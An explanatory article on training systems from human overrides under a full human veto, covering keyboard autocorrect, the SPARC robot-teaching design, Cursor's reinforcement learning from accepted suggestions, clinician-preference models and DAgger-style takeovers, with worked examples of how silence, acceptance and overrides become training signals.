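# Learning from human overrides: how systems under a full human veto perform and how they go wrong

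## What it means to learn under a full human veto

Learning from human overrides is a way of training software or robots while people use them. The system selects its next action and shows it to a person before it takes effect. The person lets it go ahead, replaces it or cancels it, and a training process then adjusts the system according to what the person did. A person has a *full veto* if they can stop or replace every action, rather than just a sample. Engineers have tried this arrangement on tutoring robots, clinical software and code editors, and most phones run a simple form of it.

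When somebody types "see you tomorow", the phone's keyboard changes the last word to "tomorrow". The correction stands unless the writer restores the old spelling before sending the message. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) explains that Google builds the suggestions, automatic corrections and next-word predictions in its Gboard keyboard from many users' typing. The training runs partly on the phones themselves so that the raw text can stay there.

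The loop has six steps. It starts with a *situation*, which is the words so far and whatever else the system can observe. The system makes a *proposal*, the action it intends to take. The person gives a *response*, which is either approval or an *override*, meaning that the person replaces or cancels the proposal. Approval often takes no effort, and a proposal that goes ahead because the person did not step in has *silent approval*. The *executed action* is what was finally done, whoever chose it. The action has an *outcome*, which may take seconds or months to appear. Finally, in the *update*, the training process changes what the system will propose in future.

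### The record of one decision

Everything before the update belongs in the record of the decision, which therefore has five fields. Here are four invented decisions from one evening's texting:

| Situation | Proposal | Response | Executed action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "see you tomorow" | "tomorrow" | types on (silent approval) | "tomorrow" | friend understands |
| "drinks at Bens" | "beans" | types on without looking (silent approval) | "beans" | friend is puzzled |
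| "bring Anja" | "Anna" | override: restores "Anja" | "Anja" | the right guest comes |
| "back form work" | "from" | override by mistake: restores "form" | "form" | friend guesses the meaning |

The keyboard was wrong about "beans" and "Anna", and the writer caught only one of those errors. The writer also undid a correction that was right. A log of only the finished messages would contain four words and would not show any of these mistakes, which is why the proposal and the response are kept as separate fields.

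*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same record for software that advises clinicians. The record contains the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action taken and a later measurement, such as blood pressure after 30 days. It also includes the clinician's identity and the payment contract that the clinic works under, but both can be recorded as part of the situation, so five fields are still enough. The outcome is the hardest field to fill because patients change insurers or get treatment elsewhere, and a keyboard cannot detect whether the right guest came.

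### Interactive machine learning

The research field behind these systems is *interactive machine learning*. In the older process, specialists collect data, train a model, show it to subject experts, and then revise it. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes a project in which biochemists would review a grouping of proteins and object to parts of it, and the specialists would then adjust the settings and call another meeting. Interactive machine learning shortens this cycle. Its updates are rapid (they immediately follow each piece of input), focused (they change one aspect of the model) and incremental (no single update changes much).

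The phrase "interactive machine learning" is older than the paper that usually gets credit for it. Ware, Frank and colleagues used it in 2000 as the title of a University of Waikato report, *Interactive machine learning*, on letting users build classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Amershi and colleagues credit Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen with introducing the term to human-computer interaction in *Interactive machine learning* (2003). Fails and Olsen's tool, Crayons, let a designer with no training in machine learning teach a computer to find things in a photograph, such as skin. The designer painted a few pixels as skin and a few as background, looked at how the program had labelled the whole picture, and painted again where the labels were wrong.

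*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) summarises a test in which ten people used Crayons with two learning algorithms. One updated faster, but the other generalised better from the pixels people painted. People completed a skin-finding task in three to four minutes on average with the slower algorithm, compared with more than ten with the faster one. The evidence is thin because there were only ten users and no statistical test, but the gap is large. It also makes sense, because a person correcting a machine spends time on every bad guess, so waiting longer for a better guess can save time overall.

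Definitions of interactive machine learning usually require that the person mean to teach. Amershi and colleagues exclude systems that pick up feedback without the user's knowledge, and Knox's course slides, *Interactive Machine Learning*, require a human who "intentionally provides input, fulfilling a teaching role." A phone keyboard doesn't meet this requirement, since most people who undo a correction just want their word back. Some systems under a full veto meet it and others don't. The difference affects how their records should be read, because a deliberate teacher may correct a small error to help the system learn, while a person in a hurry would let it go.

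### How a veto differs from a score and from occasional supervision

Much of the best-known work on human feedback has people judge what a system has already produced. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, the model writes an answer, a second model that stands in for human judgement scores it, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the first model (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Scoring after the fact is harmless in a training run, but much less so when the learner is a robot in a classroom, because the robot has already acted.

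In *From Evaluating to Teaching*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues define human control as the teacher's ability to ensure that the robot carries out a desired behaviour, and they argue that a teacher who can only evaluate lacks it. In their study, one teacher supervised a robot that helped children with a learning task. They used SPARC, a method that submits each of the robot's intended actions to the teacher before the robot carries it out. The robot could choose among 655 actions and started with no information about which to use. Its behaviour towards the children was still suitable from the first sessions, because the teacher could stop any unsuitable action.

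An override also carries more information than a score. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues point out that a person who corrects a system in real time chooses both whether to interrupt and what the system should do instead. If a keyboard enters "Anna" when the user wanted "Anja", a rating of one star out of five would show that something was wrong, but not which name the user wanted.

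Under occasional supervision, by contrast, the system acts on its own and refers some decisions to a person, typically when it is uncertain. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, would reserve the term "human-in-the-loop" for these systems, where the machine decides and people guide it. They call a system "AI-in-the-loop" when a person decides and the machine assists. A full veto falls between the two, because the machine starts every action but a person makes the final decision on each one. Many writers call all of these systems "human-in-the-loop", so a buyer or an auditor cannot tell from the label alone who can stop which actions.

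*Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of loose talk about human oversight, accepts that interactive machine learning involves a real loop but warns that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight." The warning is fair. The veto controls the current action, while the learning update affects later ones, and an engineer can switch off either and leave the other running. They can also conflict when a tired supervisor lets through a mistake that does no harm at the time, because the training process may treat it as an example of good behaviour.

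### Policy, reward and imitation

The update changes the *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses a proposal in each situation. A keyboard's policy takes the words typed so far and outputs a correction, or nothing. There are two basic ways to improve a policy from the record, and they use different fields.

One is to attach a *reward* to each proposal, a number that is high when the proposal went well, and to adjust the policy so that its average reward rises. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a worked example from Cursor, a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Suppose the designers want the editor to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and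 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above 25%. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore stay quiet below the threshold, although nobody has programmed the threshold into it. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, since it also allows for the length of a suggestion, but the principle is the same. The model that came out of this training made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

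The other way is *imitation*, in which the training process treats the executed action as correct for its situation and changes the policy to do the same. Roboticists call a closely related method learning from demonstration.

The decision about Anja shows how a reward learner and an imitator differ. The reward learner gets a signal that "Anna" was a bad proposal and has to find a better one by trial. The imitator gets "Anja" straight away, but it would copy "beans" and "form" just as readily, because a list of executed actions doesn't mark which ones were mistakes.

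### Why the record is not a neutral sample

Under a full human veto, the system chooses what to propose and the person chooses what to correct, so the log is not a fair sample of situations with a verdict on each.

The system partly determines what its records contain, because users can only accept or reject the suggestions it shows them. In Gboard, a word missing from the vocabulary never appears among the suggestions, and the keyboard may even "correct" it when the user has typed it properly, as *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) notes. So no log will contain a user's approval of such a word as a suggestion. Other systems filter suggestions deliberately. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes a Gboard feature in which one model generated possible search queries and another, which learned from users' clicks, removed the weak ones before anybody saw them. For code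 editors, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites work by Mozannar and colleagues, affiliated with GitHub, in which a filter held back a quarter of the model's completions. Programmers would have rejected 95% of those it held back, which makes it a good filter. But once it is running, they never see the 5% they would have accepted, so the record holds no approval that could show the filter to be wrong. Singh and colleagues worry about the same problem in medicine, where clinicians cannot correct a recommendation that the software has stopped making.

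The person has a less visible role in choosing which examples the program learns from. In a passage that Knox reproduces, Fails and Olsen estimated that twenty pictures of about 77,000 pixels each could yield over a million training examples. In practice there were around 100,000, because designers painted only the pixels they needed to correct. The examples therefore clustered where the program had been failing, which made them efficient for teaching but useless for measuring how often the program fails.

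Sporring separates four conditions for an error to be corrected: the error has to be on display, and the person has to be paying attention, recognise it as an error and then bother to mark it. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 proposals, all on display, and 100 of them are wrong. The person looks properly at 90 of the wrong ones, recognises 72 as wrong and overrides 54. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong proposals that the person overrides, is 54%. If the person also overrides 10 good proposals, the *override rate*, the share of all proposals that the person overrides, is 6.4%. Anyone with the log can calculate the override rate, but they can calculate the catch rate only if the outcome field identifies the 46 wrong proposals that the person did not override. Otherwise, those look the same as the 890 good proposals that the person left alone.

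Even an explicit response can mean several things. Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who get the same advice to start a patient on a heart-failure drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and accepts. A junior colleague also accepts, but she accepts 95% of the advice she gets. A nurse practitioner overrides the advice and refers the patient to a specialist, because he has never started anyone on that drug himself. A simple count gives two votes for the advice and one against, but only the experienced doctor's response carries much information about whether the advice was right.

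*Selection bias* is the general name for error of this kind, which arises because the recorded examples differ systematically from all cases.

### Three meanings of "accepted"

Training processes rarely use the whole record. They keep what was "accepted", and that word can refer to three different filters.

Learning under a full human veto can mean keeping only the executed actions, as plain imitation does. In the evening's texting, this means keeping "tomorrow", "beans", "Anja" and "form", and discarding the two proposals that the writer turned down.

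It can mean keeping only the proposals that the person approved, which leaves "tomorrow" and "beans". This is the usual sense in code completion, though developers there disagree about what counts as approval. In Ansible Lightspeed, a Red Hat tool that writes configuration code, the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion and Escape to reject it. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, considered a keypress too weak a sign of approval. They proposed "strong acceptance", which counts a suggestion only if the user afterwards edits less than half of it and leaves its critical parts unchanged. Of the tool's multi-line suggestions, 49% met this standard. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company's engineers had tuned the Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, realised that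 this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began to count the accepted characters that were still in the code later.

Systems also differ in how they label inaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents another code-completion learner, which logs a suggestion as not accepted if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. On the phone keyboard, doing nothing lets the correction through and is labeled as acceptance.

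Finally, "accepted" can mean keeping only the overrides that a later check admits. In the texting example, only "Anja" would remain, provided the check catches the slip that produced "form". Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five kinds by cause, and they would drop from the preference data any override that reflects workflow, such as when a clinician agrees with the advice but has no time for it during this visit. Senft and colleagues gave their teacher a button so she could remove data points from the learning algorithm when she had made an error. An *accepted override* is one that the training process admits as an example to learn from.

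The same four decisions can therefore yield four examples, two or one, depending on the filter, and the policies that learn from them will differ. Usage is not settled, and writers seldom say which filter they mean, which leaves the phrase "learns from accepted actions" without a definite meaning.

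## Arranging the veto: timing, silence and means of correction

Anyone who builds a full veto has to decide how long the system waits for the person. Senft and colleagues name three options: the robot acts on its proposal only after the teacher approves it, after a short delay, or immediately. This choice determines what the robot does when the teacher doesn't respond. What the system learns from that silence is a separate choice, and designers can easily make it by accident.

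### When the system acts

Under explicit approval, no proposal takes effect until the person agrees, as in code completion. A missed proposal does no harm, so this arrangement suits risky actions that can wait, such as starting a patient on a drug. However, good proposals need a response as much as bad ones do, and the system stalls whenever the person looks away. It also collects data slowly, since even at one example per second, a million examples take about 278 hours of a person's attention.

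With a short delay, the system announces each proposal and carries it out unless the person objects in time, so the person only has to respond to the bad ones. This arrangement suits frequent, mostly good proposals, provided that waiting a few seconds does not spoil them and the person keeps watching.

A system that acts at once relies on the person to take over or undo the action. The phone keyboard works this way, and the user still has a full veto because the message has not been sent. When an action takes effect immediately, the person can only limit the damage. *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) compared a delay before each action with a design in which a virtual robot acted first and the teacher scored it afterwards. The robot was learning to bake a cake in a simulated kitchen, where a wrong move, such as putting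 the spoon in the oven, ended the attempt. Even an expert following the best possible strategy had about three such failures per session when the robot acted first, and none with the delay.

Some actions suit none of the three. Senft and colleagues point out that a partly self-driving car that detects an obstacle may have no time to wait for the driver's approval. Braking hard for no reason is also dangerous, because it surprises the drivers behind. A designer who lets the car brake at once should admit that emergency braking lies outside the veto.

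Their remedy is to sort actions into types and give each type its own form of approval. For instance, a tutoring robot could praise a child after a short delay but ask before ending the lesson. The sorting should stay fixed while the system learns. Otherwise an update could move an action from "ask first" to "act at once", and the person would lose part of the veto without having agreed to it.

### SPARC and the short delay

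The best-documented delay design is SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), which came out of research on robots in therapy for autistic children. A person usually operates these robots by hand, which is tiring. In *SPARC*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues wanted the robot to take over some of this work by learning from the operator. In their first test, a second robot stood in for the child. The operator's screen showed the proposed action and a countdown. The robot could prompt the child, praise a correct move, give supportive feedback on a wrong one, or wait. If the operator chose nothing within three seconds, the robot carried out the proposed action.

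The robot also controlled when the operator could act. A proposal appeared two seconds after each of the "child's" moves, or after five seconds of inactivity, and the operator could not start an action in between. She could refuse a badly timed remark, but if she saw a good moment for one between proposals, she had to wait for the next proposal.

The kitchen simulation had no countdown. The robot looked at the object or place it was about to use, waited two seconds, and then acted. To override it, the teacher right-clicked on a different object or place, and the robot carried out the action associated with that item at that moment. This method needs almost no explanation, but some people wrongly assumed the robot could plan and clicked on objects that took two steps to reach. Senft and colleagues describe no way to cancel a proposed action without choosing another, which is awkward for a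 teacher who sees that an action is wrong but doesn't yet know a better one.

A two-second delay did little harm in the kitchen because nothing else moved while the robot waited. Supervising a robot in a classroom is harder. In the later school study, children played a game about which animals eat what, and the robot had 655 possible actions, far too many for a list of buttons. The teacher instead used a tablet showing a copy of the game, a design that Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues had set out before the study in *Toward Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Partial States for Social HRI*. If she dragged the eagle to the rat, the program worked out which action she meant. A few buttons covered remarks such as praise.

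The robot's proposals appeared on the same picture. When the robot was about to move the eagle to the rat, the tablet showed the move with a cancel button and circled both animals, because the program had based its choice on the distance between them and how much energy each had left. The teacher could do nothing and let the move go ahead, cancel it, or change the circles. Changing the circles let her correct the basis for the robot's choice without changing the move itself, which neither of the earlier versions allowed.

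However, a picture can be ambiguous. Senft and colleagues warn that the program may interpret a drag differently than the teacher intended, and that two people may read the same circles differently. The program can therefore record an override incorrectly even when the person has made no mistake.

How much time does a person need? Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, printed a log of one minute of play with the 23rd of 25 children. The robot made eight proposals in that minute, and the teacher responded to all of them:

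| Teacher's response | Number | Seconds after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Told the robot to wait | 4 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7 |
| Confirmed the proposal | 2 | 0.9, 2.3 |
| Chose a different action | 2 | 2.8, 6.1 |

One minute with one teacher is weak evidence, and the log has an unexplained "reset" before the slowest response. But the teacher took less time to stop an action than to find a better one, as one would expect. A two-second window like the kitchen's would have been long enough for every "wait" but too short for both replacements. A designer can avoid this problem by letting the first touch stop the countdown, so the person can choose a replacement without hurrying.

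The delay is meant to spare the teacher from approving good proposals, but in the same minute she dealt with every proposal by hand, so it may save little work. According to her diary, she had cancelled everything in an early session to keep out unsuitable suggestions, and ten sessions later she noticed that she was still skipping good ones by habit. Senft and colleagues attribute much of this to the robot proposing actions too often for her to judge each one properly. The rate of proposals is therefore part of the timing, and the person should be able to reduce it.

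Her first response in that minute also shows how easily a program could misread an override. The robot proposed congratulating the child, and the teacher told it to wait. The child then fed the next animal, and a second and a half after her "wait" the teacher chose the congratulation herself. She seems to have objected to the timing rather than the praise. A program that records the "wait" simply as a rejection of praise has learned the wrong lesson, even though the teacher was paying full attention.

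### What silence means

SPARC treats silence as approval, so an action nobody vetoes goes ahead and the learning program counts it as a good example. The example is reliable only if somebody is watching. When Senft and colleagues wanted the classroom robot to work alone, they replaced the teacher's tablet with a program that accepted each proposal after a short delay. A teacher who has stopped looking at the tablet also lets every proposal through, but the robot keeps learning from her silence.

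RLinf, a group that builds training software, made the opposite assumption. It counted a suggestion as rejected if the programmer made any other edit or did not press Tab within ten seconds. This rule would count a rejection when a programmer stopped to answer the phone, or liked the suggestion but typed the same code by hand.

An invented example shows the error in each assumption. Suppose a person is distracted during half of 100 proposals, and the wrong proposals are split evenly between the two halves. The person responds correctly every time when paying attention and does nothing when distracted.

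| Wrong proposals per 100 | If silence counts as approval | If silence counts as rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 approvals, 10 of them false | 60 rejections, 40 of them false |
| 4 | 98 approvals, 2 of them false | 52 rejections, 48 of them false |

In the first row, counting silence as approval gives a more accurate record, with 11% of the recorded approvals false. Counting it as rejection makes 67% of the recorded rejections false. The gap widens as the system improves, because more of the proposals that a distracted person ignores are good. In the second row, 92% of the recorded rejections are false.

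The errors do different damage. If silence counts as approval in a delay design, all ten of the missed errors in the first row are carried out, and the system learns to repeat them. If silence counts as rejection in an approval design, nothing bad happens at the time, but the system learns to withhold suggestions that people would have liked. When a false approval could hurt somebody, it may be worth accepting many false rejections to avoid it.

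RLinf's published results don't show how well the ten-second rule works with real programmers. The group had too few users, so it had a language model score the completions from 0 to 10 instead. Average scores on the test set rose from 4.5 to 6.9, a large gain. But a language model doesn't get distracted the way a programmer might, so the experiment could not show how distraction affects the data.

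A system can look at what the person does next instead of applying a fixed rule. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model rereads its own past conversations and labels the user's next remark as positive or negative feedback, with "neutral" as a third label in one version. Moving on to the next stage of the task can count as positive. This captures more than a timer does, but it still needs a default for unclear cases, and the prompt instructs the model to lean towards negative when a remark sounds neutral. The method also needs a next remark to interpret, which it won't have if the user has left the room.

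The safest basic step is to record silence separately from approval. A confirm button, like the one the classroom teacher used twice in that minute, shows whether she agreed or the time ran out. The designer can then let an action go ahead after silence without also using it as a training example. In a delay design with few confirmations, however, this would leave the learner with little except overrides. The kitchen version of SPARC compromised by giving a silently approved action half the credit of one that the teacher had commanded.

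### Putting mistakes right afterwards

Some mistakes will get through even a good arrangement. Senft and colleagues divide recovery into removing the bad example from what the system learns and repairing what the action did in the world. The classroom teacher had a delete button for removing bad examples, but they had planned no way to repair an action's effects because they had assumed that her behaviour would always be correct.

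How well a delete button works depends on how the system stores what it has learned. The classroom program kept its examples separately and compared each new situation with them, so deleting an example removed its influence completely. The first version of SPARC retrained a small neural network on all past decisions after every new one, so a deleted decision would drop out at the next retraining. The kitchen program blended each response into a running score for the action, and a mistaken approval stayed in that score until later corrections outweighed it. In large models that train continuously on live feedback, as RLinf's system is designed to do, deleting the log entry does not reverse the update. An engineer would have to return to an earlier copy of the model and retrain it without the bad example.

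An example deleted from the training data should stay in the log, because anyone who later wants to work out the catch rate will need it. The button also depends on the person noticing the mistake, and someone who missed a bad proposal through inattention will probably not go back to delete it. Showing them a short list of recent silent approvals at a quiet moment would give them a second chance to notice it.

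Repairing an action's effects on the world is harder because many actions can't be reversed. The system that Senft and colleagues compared with SPARC tried to undo its last action whenever the teacher scored it badly. The robot can put down a bowl it has picked up, but it can't undo putting a spoon in the oven. In a classroom, the robot can drag an animal back to where it was, but the child has already seen the hint. For social mistakes, the researchers suggested that a future robot should apologise so that people keep trusting it and the session can continue.

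The two jobs also interact. In the kitchen version, every action the robot carried out earned credit. Suppose the robot wrongly moves left while the teacher is looking away, and she then sends it back to the right. The kitchen is as it was, but both moves have earned credit, so the robot may start going back and forth between the two places. Senft and colleagues describe such loops, which the teacher had to break by guiding the robot out by hand. Some participants kept trying the same command. A repair therefore needs its own label in the record, so that the training process can leave out both the mistake and the move that undid it.

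## Choosing what the system learns from each response

Before the system can learn from a log of approvals and overrides, a designer has to decide how to turn each entry into a training signal. For example, in the evening's texting, the writer let "tomorrow" through and replaced "Anna" with "Anja". Designers mostly choose among four update rules, and each gives a different result for these two entries.

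| Update rule | After the silent approval of "tomorrow" | After the override of "Anna" |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the executed action | Small credit for "tomorrow" | Larger credit for "Anja", nothing for "Anna" |
| Reward acceptance | Credit for "tomorrow" | Penalty for "Anna", nothing for "Anja" |
| Learn a preference | "tomorrow" ranks above leaving the word alone | "Anja" ranks above "Anna" |
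| Copy the takeover | Nothing | "Anja" becomes an example to copy |

Each rule also assumes something about the person, such as that they were watching or that their replacement was right. A designer who knows which assumptions are safe can usually eliminate some of the rules.

### Reinforcing the executed action

SPARC rewards whatever action the robot ends up taking. In the kitchen study, Senft and colleagues set the reward at 0.25 for a proposal the teacher let through and 0.5 for an action the teacher chose instead. The overridden proposal received no reward or penalty.

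The robot keeps a score, Q(*s*, *a*), for every action *a* in every situation *s*, and proposes the action with the highest score. After acting, it updates the score of the executed action:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max Q(*s*, ·) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward, *α* sets how far one response can move the score, and the *γ* term adds a share of the best score already held in that situation. This is a modified form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Ordinary Q-learning uses the best score in the *next* situation instead, so credit for a finished cake gradually reaches the steps that led to it. Senft and colleagues removed this spread of credit so that everything the robot learned would come from the teacher, and they expected the full method to perform better.

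An invented example, with *α* at 0.1 and no *γ* term, shows how quickly an override takes effect. A wrong action that the teacher has failed to override three times has a score of about 0.068. One override raises the replacement's score from zero to 0.05, so the robot proposes the wrong action again next time. A second override raises it to 0.095, and the robot switches. Silent approvals alone can never raise an action's score above 0.25, while repeated overrides move the replacement's score towards 0.5, so the robot will eventually switch if the teacher keeps overriding. She will need more overrides if she once commanded the wrong action herself, because overriding an action doesn't lower its score.

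The classroom robot seems to have learned from proposals that the teacher cancelled, but not from those she replaced. Senft and colleagues (2019) write in their methods section that the program stored refused proposals with a reward of −1 and accepted ones with +1. But in their account of the sample minute, they write that when the teacher selected a different action, the robot's suggestion "was not considered". The two passages are consistent if "refused" covers only cancelled proposals and if, when the teacher replaced a proposal, only her replacement went into memory.

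The teacher's rejection therefore produced a negative example only when she offered no replacement. If "wait" worked as a refusal, as it seems to have, the sample minute produced four negative examples, none of them from the two proposals she replaced. The memory would also hold the mistimed congratulation twice in nearly the same situation, once as a negative example and once as a positive one.

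These negative examples directly affect later proposals. Twice a second, the program looks up the most similar stored example of each action, comparing only the features that the teacher marked as relevant, and estimates the reward from it. If the teacher refused praise for the child in the closest example, the program holds the praise back.

Reinforcing the executed action suits a system supervised by one competent person who has time to give only a few examples, because nearly every response yields a usable example and nobody has to measure outcomes. The method assumes that the supervisor would have stopped any bad action, and even an attentive supervisor passes her own limits on to the system.

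### Rewarding acceptance

Cursor's Tab feature learns from whether programmers accept a suggestion, not from what they type instead. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with a 25% threshold, but the same method works for other thresholds. A system can be trained to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance, *p*, is above some threshold *t* by giving an acceptance a reward of 1 − *t*, a rejection −*t*, and showing nothing 0. The average reward for showing a suggestion is then *p* − *t*, which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. Setting *t* to 0.25 gives the rewards in Cursor's illustration, 0.75 and −0.25. The threshold should reflect what the two outcomes are worth. If a good suggestion saves six seconds of typing and a bad one wastes two seconds of reading, showing it breaks even when 6*p* = 2(1 − *p*), so the threshold is again 25%.

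Cursor raises the average reward with a *policy gradient* method. The model varies its suggestions, and the training process makes each one more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. In symbols, it moves the model's parameters in the direction of

the average of *R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*),

where *R* is the reward, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model makes suggestion *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ log *π* is the change in the parameters that would most increase that probability. With the illustrative rewards, an acceptance pushes the model in that direction with a strength of 0.75, and a rejection pushes it the opposite way with a strength of 0.25.

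The average has to cover suggestions from the current model. After an update, the old log comes from a model no longer in use, so the company has to release the new version and collect fresh responses. Jackson and colleagues report that one cycle takes an hour and a half to two hours. Each suggestion yields only a single number to learn from, so a product with a few dozen users could not collect enough responses to keep up this pace.

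A simpler option is to leave the model alone and filter its output. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on findings by the programmer Parth Thakkar, report that GitHub Copilot did this in 2022. A small separate model used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had taken the previous suggestion, to score each suggestion, and Copilot hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted a model that didn't produce bad suggestions, and a filter can only hide them.

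Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming they wrote the same amount of code. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487, which benefits people who dislike interruptions. The result is stronger evidence that the model learned when not to make a suggestion than that its suggestions got better.

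Rewarding acceptance works best when there are many users, a bad suggestion does little harm and nobody can reliably say what the right action would have been. It relies on people accepting what is good for them. That is plausible when a programmer reads a line of code before pressing Tab, but much less so when they only skim a long suggestion.

### Learning a preference between the proposal and its replacement

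Singh and colleagues treat each clinician's override as a comparison between the recommendation and its replacement. They assume that every action has a hidden value *R*, which depends on the patient's state *s* and the clinic's payment contract *c*. The probability that a clinician prefers the replacement *a*′ to the recommendation *r* is then

P(*a*′ preferred to *r*) = *σ*(*β* [*R*(*s*, *a*′, *c*) − *R*(*s*, *r*, *c*)]),

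where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If both actions are equally good, the probability is 50%, and it rises as the replacement gets better. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers of chatbots also use to learn from human comparisons.

Singh and colleagues add a *β* that varies with the clinician. They set *β* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*, where *κ* is the clinician's capability in the relevant field, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that *β*₀ is 0.5, *β*₁ is 2, and the replacement is better by one unit. A clinician with a capability of 0.9 would prefer it 91% of the time, and one with a capability of 0.1 only 67% of the time. An override from the second clinician is therefore weaker evidence, and training should change the values less in response. Their training formula also multiplies each example by *β*. An engineer should check whether to use *β*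 both in the preference probability and as a multiplier, because with these numbers the capable clinician's first override would then count about eleven times as much as the other's, instead of about three times.

The weighting is meant to prevent a failure that Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*. For example, 35 of 50 clinicians might override a correct recommendation to start a heart-failure drug because they have never prescribed it and don't feel confident. A system that counts every override equally would treat these overrides as evidence that the drug is a poor choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues want the system to treat them as a sign that the clinicians need support, such as a dosing schedule next to the recommendation.

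The correct lesson therefore depends on why the clinician disagreed. They distinguish five causes:

| Cause of the override | Example | What the update should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient mentions having stopped a medicine, which isn't in the chart | The software's description of the patient |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high | The value of the recommendation |
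| Workflow | There is no time to explain the drug in this visit | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a specialist to sign off | The software's description of the clinic's rules |
| Capability | A nurse has never started anyone on this drug | The estimate of the nurse's capability |

Clinicians rarely state the cause, so the software has to estimate it from their past overrides, what colleagues did in similar cases and the replacement. The record therefore needs all the fields described earlier, including the clinician's identity and the contract. A rejection without a replacement doesn't show what the clinician preferred, so Singh and colleagues would link each rejected recommendation to whatever the clinician did next for that patient. They would store changes as structured data (drug, dose, route and frequency), so that halving a dose shows that the drug was right but the amount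 was wrong. Recording a response has to take only one or two clicks, since even ten seconds would be too slow in a busy clinic.

Approvals are harder to learn from than overrides because they provide no second action to compare with the recommendation. Singh and colleagues instead compare the accepted recommendation with what would have happened by default. They also propose giving approvals little weight in the first weeks, before outcomes show which clinicians approve everything.

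The most serious difficulty is that the values and the capabilities depend on each other. The training process holds the values fixed and estimates each clinician's capability from how well those values predict the clinician's responses. It then holds the capabilities fixed, updates the values, and repeats. A clinician who keeps disagreeing with the software will therefore look less capable and have less influence, even if the software is wrong. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, and their remedy is to check the finished model against patients' later health and reject it if the actions it prefers are associated with worse outcomes. This is the right kind of check, but it requires separating the effect of a decision from how ill the patient already was, which is hard to do with ordinary clinical records.

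Nobody has yet published a test of the framework. It came from work at a single deployment, and Singh and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that validation was under way. Their estimate that one clinician would produce 10,000 to 15,000 responses in six months illustrates scale and does not describe an actual dataset.

A preference rule makes sense when several people of different skill supervise the same system and the actions they substitute for its recommendations are recorded. With only one supervisor, there is nobody to compare them with, so the software can't distinguish poor judgement from a bad recommendation. A designer could still learn from the comparisons between recommendations and substitutes, but would have to weight them all equally.

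### Learning from takeovers: DAgger to RLIF

In robotics, an override is often a *takeover*, in which a person seizes the controls while the robot is moving, steers for a few seconds and hands them back. If a robot arm receives 50 commands a second, a ten-second takeover provides 500 corrected actions, so the system can learn a great deal from one override.

Engineers turned to takeovers because copying recorded demonstrations, known as *behavioural cloning*, breaks down on long tasks. A small error puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make another. A robot that has a 1% chance of erring at each step, and gets every step wrong after its first error, will make about 37 wrong moves on average over 100 steps, compared with one if it could recover immediately after each error.

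DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, addressed this in 2011. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed the following loop:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask an expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

The expert's answers now cover the robot's own mistakes. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, count this among the main advantages of teaching during execution, because the learner's behaviour determines which situations enter the data. DAgger also came with mathematical bounds on the number of errors. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that these bounds depend on the policy being able to fit the expert's answers closely, and don't guarantee good performance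 from limited data.

DAgger is tiring for a human expert, who has to label every situation, including those where the robot was doing fine. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert watches and takes over when the robot struggles, and only the expert's steering becomes training data. The system treats the expert's silence as neither approval nor rejection. This avoids the false approvals that a timer creates, but it also discards most of what happened.

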